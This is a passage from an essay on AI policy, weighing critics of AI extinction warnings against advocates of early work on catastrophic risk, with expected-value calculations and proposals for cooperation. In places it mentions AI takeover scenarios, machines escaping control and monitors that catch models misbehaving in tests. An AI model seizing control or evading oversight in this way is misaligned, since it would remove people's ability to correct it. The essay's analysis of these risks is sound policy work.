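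Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories instead believed that runaway AI needed some unpredictable scientific advance, then other AI risks were more urgent, and people could start reducing those immediately. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held the second view, and wanted extreme risks to remain part of the conversation without dominating it.

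The dilemma is a fair test of sincerity, but it overlooks the possibility that a leader believes both that the danger is near and that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. It also assumes that most insiders think the danger is distant, which is less true now. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

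The editors of Nature took the critics' side in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2023), which disagrees with the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a "fantasy". They also said that language models can't understand text or reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys.

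Later events have undermined that last claim. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would need impractical amounts of computing power. Hanna and Bender's confidence that worse harms are imaginary depends on the claim, but their account of present harms does not.

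They repeated the argument in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Wink's (2026) review of the book, *Forget the AI boosters and doomers*, describes a "current harms" movement which holds that both praise for the technology and fear of it come from over-enthusiasm. Bender told GeekWire that the term "artificial intelligence" itself "sells the tech as more than it is".

### AlgorithmWatch's version

The most careful statement of the view comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to giving superintelligence "outsized attention" while existing systems go ungoverned, and direct their criticism at longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by weighing evidence and expected outcomes.

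They first object to determinism. If people assume that superintelligence is coming, the policy question becomes how to align it with human values, and nobody asks whether to build it or who should decide.

Loi and colleagues also object to the expected-value calculation, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by its probability. If the outcome includes the loss of nearly endless future generations, even a 1 percent chance outweighs any harm that affects only people alive today. They argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody has a sound basis for the probability. They add that the calculation favours harms that are easy to count, such as deaths from extinction, over violations of dignity or rights. Such violations have no obvious number, and many people think that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh them anyway.

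This is a good objection to arguments that rest on trillions of future people, but the case for concern about extinction doesn't depend on counting them. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues could still reject the 1 percent as guesswork, but the disagreement would then be about how likely the disaster is rather than about longtermism.

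Their most interesting point is about a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They think longtermists have a blind spot for such chains because the chains are hard to model, and they accept that showing this would take empirical research. If the chain is real, longtermists have a strong reason to care about near-term harms, which fits poorly with the paper's claim elsewhere that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds".

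### How warnings could do harm

The critics describe several ways in which warnings of catastrophe could hurt people. They often treat these as one, but each could occur without the others.

The simplest way warnings of catastrophe could hide near-term harms is by using up limited press and political attention. Hanna and Bender write that research reports from company laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Defendants in American courts are among the people who might lose out. Crawford and Calo cite a 2016 investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica found that software judges widely used to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. But warnings of catastrophe take attention from these defendants only if total attention to AI is roughly fixed. If frightening stories make people more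 interested in AI of every kind, the defendants could benefit. Finding out which happens would require surveys and records of spending and lawmaking.

A second concern is who has authority in the debate. According to a Nature editorial, republished in extract by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, doomsday talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told Nature that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, from the University of Washington, describes a paper in which academic ethicists make a similar complaint about technology leaders.

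The Chicago police's use of an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting shows why the choice of experts matters. Crawford and Calo cite a 2016 study which found that the algorithm made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. They wanted researchers to consult residents about the police data, and to ask whether the police applied similar techniques to predict misconduct by officers. Executives who worry about superintelligence are unlikely to ask about police misconduct. Unlike the argument about limited attention, the argument about who counts as an expert would hold even if public concern about every kind of AI harm were rising, because the same few people could still decide which problems count.

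Gebru and colleagues add that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves responsibility from companies to imagined machines. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they write. Crawford and Calo describe a hospital case that illustrates this. A machine-learning system for predicting complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care, and the system classed them as low risk. The error came from the hospital's procedures and the decision to train the system on its records, not from any intention of the machine's.

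People can fear rogue machines and still hold the companies that build them responsible, just as a dog's owner is responsible for its bites even though the dog decides to bite. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (November 2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, so at least some people who believe that machines can escape control still blame the makers.

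The Nature editorial also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and makes nations compete to develop it first. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender telling National Geographic in January 2026 that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money". The resulting enthusiasm can harm workers. Hanna and Bender describe employers who lay people off from stable jobs and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the machines' output, a prospect that helped lead Hollywood's writers and actors to strike in 2023. Investors have other reasons to invest in AI, such as its revenue, and it is hard to say how much the warnings add.

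The arms-race argument is more troubling, because it applies even if the warnings are true. A government that believes a machine could dominate the world has a reason to want to get it first. Military use of AI has grown. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers flagged this as an emerging risk of current harm. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also remarked on the change in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The organisation behind the pause letter was therefore drawing attention to a harm that its critics had accused such warnings of encouraging.

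Finally, the people already harmed go unheard. Gebru and colleagues list some who should have a say: immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, gig workers struggling to pay their bills, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems. Hanna and Bender describe filtering and labelling work as repetitive and often traumatic, and say that worldwide competition drives down pay for the contractors who do it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and worked at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

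The complaint also extends to the rules that govern AI in poorer countries. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that countries in the global South will have to live with AI systems and laws designed by richer countries. They borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which a group's experience is missing from collective understanding because the group has little part in shaping that understanding. If data labelers don't help write the rules, for example, the rules may have no category for what happened to them. Gwagwa and Mollema write mostly about possible future harms, such as that gendered chatbots could impose new expectations on women in African communities. So concern for people whom AI governance overlooks can also involve forecasts of harms that nobody has yet documented.

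### The charge of regulatory capture

Some on the political right and in the industry make a related accusation, that the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep competitors out. The most prominent advocate of this view in 2026 was David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March and then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology.

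On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves, but he objected to their asking for something in return, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He said they wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Two days after the essay appeared, he suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fears of AI harming people were overblown: "I think this is becoming a panic."

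In October Sacks posted about a draft bill that Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. The bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His reasoning is sound in that a fixed threshold will catch smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, but legislators could raise the threshold as the frontier moves.

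The leaders of the main AI laboratories made their most far-reaching proposals on 30 November. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help develop the next. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of safeguards required before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and wrote that its requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

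Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit costs $1 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses a hundredth of one percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million loses a fifth. How far this applies to the November proposals depends on whether they cover such a start-up. VandeHei and Allen add that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and customise, so exempting them has a drawback.

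Mistral, a French company that releases models for others to download and adapt, made a similar complaint in July after the Future of Life Institute ranked it last on safety. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Mistral and Anthropic take opposite sides on this, and each has an obvious interest in its position.

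Sacks and the ethics critics agree that the companies warning of catastrophe stand to gain from their warnings, but they disagree about the remedy. Sacks wants product liability and market pressure to discipline AI companies, without an approval regime. Gebru and colleagues want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and Lazar and colleagues want stronger institutions. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Timothy Noah (2026) also fears regulatory capture but wants regulation. He calls Trump "a fool to say no regulation's needed", but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

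There is some common ground on liability, since Gebru and colleagues also want builders held to account for what their products do. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. But liability has gaps for both near-term harms and catastrophes. A defendant will struggle to show that a risk score was defective without learning how it was calculated. A large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay, or leave nobody to sue.

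### Testing the motive argument

Both versions of the critique include suspicion about the motives behind the warnings. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. A writer in The Conversation gave a plausible reason for this suspicion. Researchers had published almost everything needed to build ChatGPT, so competitors could copy it, and a company in that position can protect itself with rules that are hard to meet.

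The companies often haven't welcomed safety laws, though one would expect them to if that explanation were complete. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives had backed Trump's programme of deregulation, then complained that his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. The companies may still be acting out of self-interest, because a company can fight one bill and draft another. Their record suggests that they want rules on their own terms, which they could want whether or not they feared catastrophe.

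The motive argument also does not easily explain warnings from people who gain nothing from the companies' success, or who give something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

The clearest counterexample is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, which had also organised the 2023 extinction statement. It came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses the company of a "reckless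 attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record.

The signatories include people who fear extinction, such as Tegmark and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, who doubt it. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 Asilomar panel, signed too. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that the signatories range from Nobel and Turing prize winners to "Beff Jezos", the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Some run AI companies. The list therefore can't be used to count the people who expect a catastrophe. But it shows that the leading organisers of alarm are not simply promoting the AI companies, and that a person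 can accuse Anthropic of seeking self-serving rules while believing that its technology is dangerous.

Advocacy groups have interests as well. Reuters reported in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while setting up his own AI company. But if a financial interest were enough to refute a warning, Mistral's financial interest would also refute its reassurance.

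### If the motives are sincere

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff dismissed the 2023 extinction statement as a form of bluffing, but told Popular Science of its signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Much of the critique holds even if the signatories are sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks his concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". However, VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic did push back its release schedule and delay the start of training its next model by six weeks.

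Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not design its own oversight, however good its leaders' intentions. This objection doesn't depend on how worried Amodei is. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, work inside each laboratory with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator invited in by a company has no such backing.

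Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they would eventually apply to join them, and if they earned the same, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, though his argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

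Sincere leaders are also likely to propose rules modelled on what their own companies already do, because they know those practices best and believe in them. Karpf says Amodei's proposals follow this pattern. The rules might still be good, but people outside the company need to judge that, and those people may notice harms its leaders have never had to consider. Karpf would start with existing law, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

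Sincerity would not answer the complaints about authority and exclusion either. An executive who believes the warnings takes up as much of a legislator's time as one who doesn't, and knows no more about what data labellers are paid. But sincerity does undermine the argument that the danger must be unreal because the companies have an interest in warning about it.

So far the warnings have not produced the regulation that Sacks fears. On 29 September 2026, the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

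## The view that acting early is justified and need not compete with near-term work

People who want early work on catastrophic AI risk answer the critics in two ways. They argue that even a small chance of an irreversible loss can justify a large effort, and that safeguards may take longer to develop than the world will have once the danger is obvious. They also argue that near-term and long-term work overlap so much that asking which should come first is often a mistake. This second argument fits a little awkwardly with the first, which gives people a reason to compare the two kinds of work.

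### Lead time

Ng thought that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to act, because they could not know in advance how long the work would take. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world already spends heavily on making AI more capable. He wrote that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

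Uncertainty about dates strengthens this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards take 15 years to develop and that dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in 10, 20 or 40 years. If work starts now, the chance that the safeguards will be ready in time is two in three. People who plan around the average wait, about 23 years, might start eight years later. They would then finish in time only if the systems take 40 years to arrive, which lowers the chance to one in three.

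The case for acting early doesn't require superintelligence to be close. In an essay for Scientific American, Russell wrote that there were probably decades to plan. When Etzioni polled AAAI fellows in 2016, Russell was among those who put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and Etzioni took such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. They added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was criticising, had expressly denied that his case depended on an imminent breakthrough. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and defended the use of data, but did not address the point about timing.

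Russell also warns against confidence that the technology will never arrive. The 2016 report from AI100, the century-long Stanford study, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He found no argument for this in the report and suspected that its writers were defending their field against a perceived attack. His favourite precedent is Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One famous mistake doesn't prove much, since plenty of experts have predicted breakthroughs that never came.

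The asteroid comparison makes the case for early work look stronger than it is in one respect, because astronomers would know the date of the collision and that they had to change the asteroid's course. Ng complained that nobody knew what to do about AI. Russell answers with a specific proposal, which is to replace what he calls the "standard model" of AI with a different foundation for the whole field. In the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Since people can't write down everything they care about, a powerful enough machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell says this failure is already visible in social-media algorithms, which learned to get more clicks by changing what their users wanted.

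So the early work Russell proposes would start from a fault in existing products, which makes it more productive than Ng supposed. People who start early accept that they will waste some effort, and this work could still turn out to address the wrong kind of machine. Russell's article does not discuss language models, which soon became the main route to more general AI.

Etzioni and others have complained that talk of danger ignores the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell thinks this is backwards, because failing to address the dangers can mean losing the benefits. His example is nuclear power, which in the two decades from 1991 added capacity at about a tenth of its pace just before the Chernobyl accident. Pinker expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell replies that such a culture consists of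 people pointing out how things could fail, so it can't be a reason for them to keep quiet.

### When an unlikely disaster deserves attention

The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big bang, low bar* in answer to the Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The title is meant as a slogan for the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency-room doctors follow this rule when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on the side that risks the worse error. Price concludes that people who want to set aside existential risk from AI need much stronger evidence than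 people who want to take it seriously.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

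For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Ng gave the US Senate forum the same figure for the chance of human extinction. If Ng is right, the risk only just meets Price's standard. But the aviation figure is based on tens of millions of flights a year, and Ng has no comparable record. An expert could sincerely believe that the danger is remote without having enough evidence to justify that much confidence.

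Price makes a good case against dismissing the danger, but a weaker one for any particular response to it. NASA would have lost little by waiting for a warmer day to launch Challenger. Precautions against AI may require far greater sacrifices, and some could be dangerous themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that defending against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few hands. If that might lead to a lasting tyranny, Price's "big bang, low bar" principle implies that even a small chance of it should be taken seriously too.

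Price also accepts that time and money are limited, so people have to choose. They can use the rule to decide which dangers to look at, but they still need some way to compare what their efforts would achieve.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people now alive. The expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives. A programme that cut the chance by one hundredth of its value, from 0.1 percent to 0.099 percent, would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Cutting it by one millionth of its value would save 8. These figures are averages over a very small chance that the programme saves everyone and a much larger chance that it changes nothing.

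Suppose the same money could instead spare 100,000 people a harm that is certain but not fatal, such as losing a year of welfare payments through a software error. To compare the programmes, someone has to judge how bad that harm is relative to a death.

| Cut in the risk, as a share of its value | Expected lives saved | The near-term programme does more good if each harm is at least as bad as |
|---|---|---|
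| One hundredth | 80,000 | 0.8 of a death |
| One ten-thousandth | 800 | 0.008 of a death |
| One millionth | 8 | 0.00008 of a death |

If losing a year's payments is a hundredth as bad as dying, the near-term work on welfare software is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives. The work on catastrophe does the same amount of good if it cuts the risk by one part in 8,000, and more if the cut is larger.

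The break-even cut also depends on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the break-even cut is one part in 800,000. At Ng's figure of one in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 lives, so the near-term programme would save more lives even if the other removed the danger completely. Anyone who trusts Ng's figure and counts only people now alive therefore has a sound reason to put the near-term programme first.

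For everyone else, the answer depends mostly on how much the programme would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that. Engineers can tell whether a new seal makes rockets safer because rockets fly often, but we have only one world to observe and no past AI catastrophes to count. Researchers can measure how often a monitoring system catches a model misbehaving in a test, but they cannot convert that result into a change in the chance of disaster. The programme could even increase the risk if research meant to make AI safer also made it more useful and so sped up its development.

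A well-known calculation about biological risk has the same gap. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to prevent biological catastrophes. According to Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, they put the resulting cut in the risk at 1 percent and calculated the cost of each year of life from that figure. If the money cut the risk by only 0.01 percent, each year of life would cost a hundred times as much.

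The lack of an estimate of how much early work on AI risk would achieve supports neither side, because a critic who is sure that near-term work does more good is also guessing.

### Thorstad's objections

The worked example counts only people alive now, but many longtermists also count future generations. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones, but he disputes the longtermists' arithmetic.

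Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He reasoned that if humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10 million billion future lives, and a one in 100 million chance of saving them would save 100 million on average. Thorstad points out that this calculation requires the risk to be the total over the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be no more than about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20 percent. So Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction in total risk would require enormous reductions in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

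Thorstad also thinks these calculations overlook background risk. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. One version of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model estimated that their programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, but with a 1 percent risk it stayed at $18 to $50. By his reading of figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

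Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives a simple model of why this happens. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose neither changes.

1. If humanity gets through this century, its expected future, counting this century, is worth *v*/*r*. With a risk of 20 percent per century, that is five centuries.
2. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*.
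3. The programme is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

In this model, the value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a greater danger leaves more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20 percent or 2 percent, so a person who is very pessimistic about survival has no more reason to work on it than an optimist. Thorstad adds that cutting the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, and a trillionth of that is about ten months of one person's life.

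This defeats the claim that even tiny reductions in risk have astronomical value, but it leaves a strong case for larger ones. In the same model, cutting the risk by one hundredth is worth a year of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad's objections therefore make the argument depend on how much the risk is reduced.

Longtermists can avoid the model's conclusion by supposing that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Surviving this century would then secure an extremely long future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) suggests that the arguments for this are too weak unless they appeal to AI, such as the hope that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from every other threat. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe would then depend on a second forecast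 about superintelligence, at least as speculative as the first.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, replies that these corrections take only a few zeros off an immense number. It cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people and gives some weight to the possibility that the risk of extinction falls almost to zero. The arithmetic is right, but it shows why many people distrust such calculations. With numbers this large, even a tiny chance of affecting the future outweighs any good that someone could certainly do today. Philosophers call this fanaticism and illustrate it with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that, by this reasoning, you should hand it over even if you think he is almost certainly lying.

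Price correctly answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but a programme's chance of preventing the disaster can still be tiny. In the worked example, the programme that cuts a 0.1 percent risk by one millionth of its size has a one in a billion chance of preventing the disaster. Someone could refuse to fund it and still think that a 0.1 percent risk of killing everyone is serious. The objection has less force for a government deciding whether to support a whole field of research, because thousands of researchers together might cut the risk by much more than any one of them.

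### Whether "near-term" and "long-term" are useful categories

Other writers doubt that people have to choose between near-term and long-term work as often as the argument assumes. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it is a mistake to see the two as disconnected. They think people who worry about the distant future should care about current policy because decisions made now may limit the choices available later. They also think those who work on immediate problems could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

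Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, go further and take the labels apart. They find that people use the same two words for four different distinctions, each of which is a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead.
- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or more speculative ones.
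- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or mainly very large ones.

A lending algorithm that keeps poor families poor for generations uses current technology but has long-term effects. A debate divided into "near-term" and "long-term" sides can easily overlook such cases, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected them. They also think these labels caused some of the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom, who seemed to disagree about when superintelligence would arrive but actually disagreed about whether work on it was important and useful now. The labels also fit less well than they used to. Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity might not survive five years is about the near term, and biased software will probably still be in use at the end of that period.

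But Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that better labels don't remove the disagreement. They accept that working on the most extreme problems and working on the most certain ones are "somewhat in tension", and suggest that this may be the main source of division between the two communities. The worked example involves the same tension, since one programme offers a small chance of a huge benefit and the other offers a sure but modest one. They also mention moral disagreements that no forecast could settle, such as whether people owe more to those alive today, or to the worst off, than to future generations.

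### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two communities cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who need to act urgently but can't soon resolve a deep disagreement settle on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, countries with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

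Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe. In the last case, both groups could support the same law, one because it is concerned about surveillance by companies and governments today, and the other because it fears that a future regime could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

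Stix and Maas argue from history that researchers have more influence on policy when they are united. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in the early 2000s and, in their view, missed a chance to influence policy. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 arms control treaty. Stix and Maas also count as a success the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, whose symbolism the 2009 panel borrowed. These three cases make the idea plausible, but they were chosen to support it, so they can't show how often unity works.

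Stix and Maas acknowledge limits to their proposal. An agreement reached without settling the reasons for it may collapse when circumstances change, and it may stop a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. It could also become a principle too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as that developers should be responsible. They also acknowledge that some projects will matter to only one of the two groups.

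Sætra and Danaher wrote *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) a few weeks after the 2023 extinction statement had divided the field. They recommend the methods companies use to manage risk, which begin by charting each danger's likelihood against its impact. They tentatively rate human extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. They note that a chemicals company will plan both for spills next month and for the day its whole business model fails. After assessing a risk, the company can tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A government could therefore acknowledge the danger of extinction and decide to do nothing about it for now.

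Such a chart can show that two dangers can both be real, but it is much less useful for dividing a budget between them, because "low" likelihood could mean one in 20 or one in 10 million, and the worked example shows how much that difference matters. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics will refuse to fill in the chart at all. Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. For critics like her, treating extinction as one risk among others already concedes too much.

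These critics might also notice that the proposals for a truce came from institutes known for work on long-term dangers. Prunkl published from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Maas from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This does not weaken their arguments, but it may explain why the proposals have not persuaded everyone.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) connects the two sets of concerns by treating near-term harms as a possible cause of existential catastrophe. It distinguishes "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single main cause, such as a superintelligence that seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up over years, as many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it might once have survived triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

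Kasirzadeh uses the study of complex systems to explain how this could happen. A local failure spreads through connected systems, as when the loss of one power station overloads others. Effects then reinforce one another. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, which leads the government to increase surveillance. Past a certain threshold, a small shock can suddenly change the whole system.

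Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named for its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has removed nearly 40 percent of earlier jobs, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust their institutions or one another, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

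One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic did show that trouble can spread across the world, but it doesn't show that the damage would last, because most of the disrupted systems recovered.

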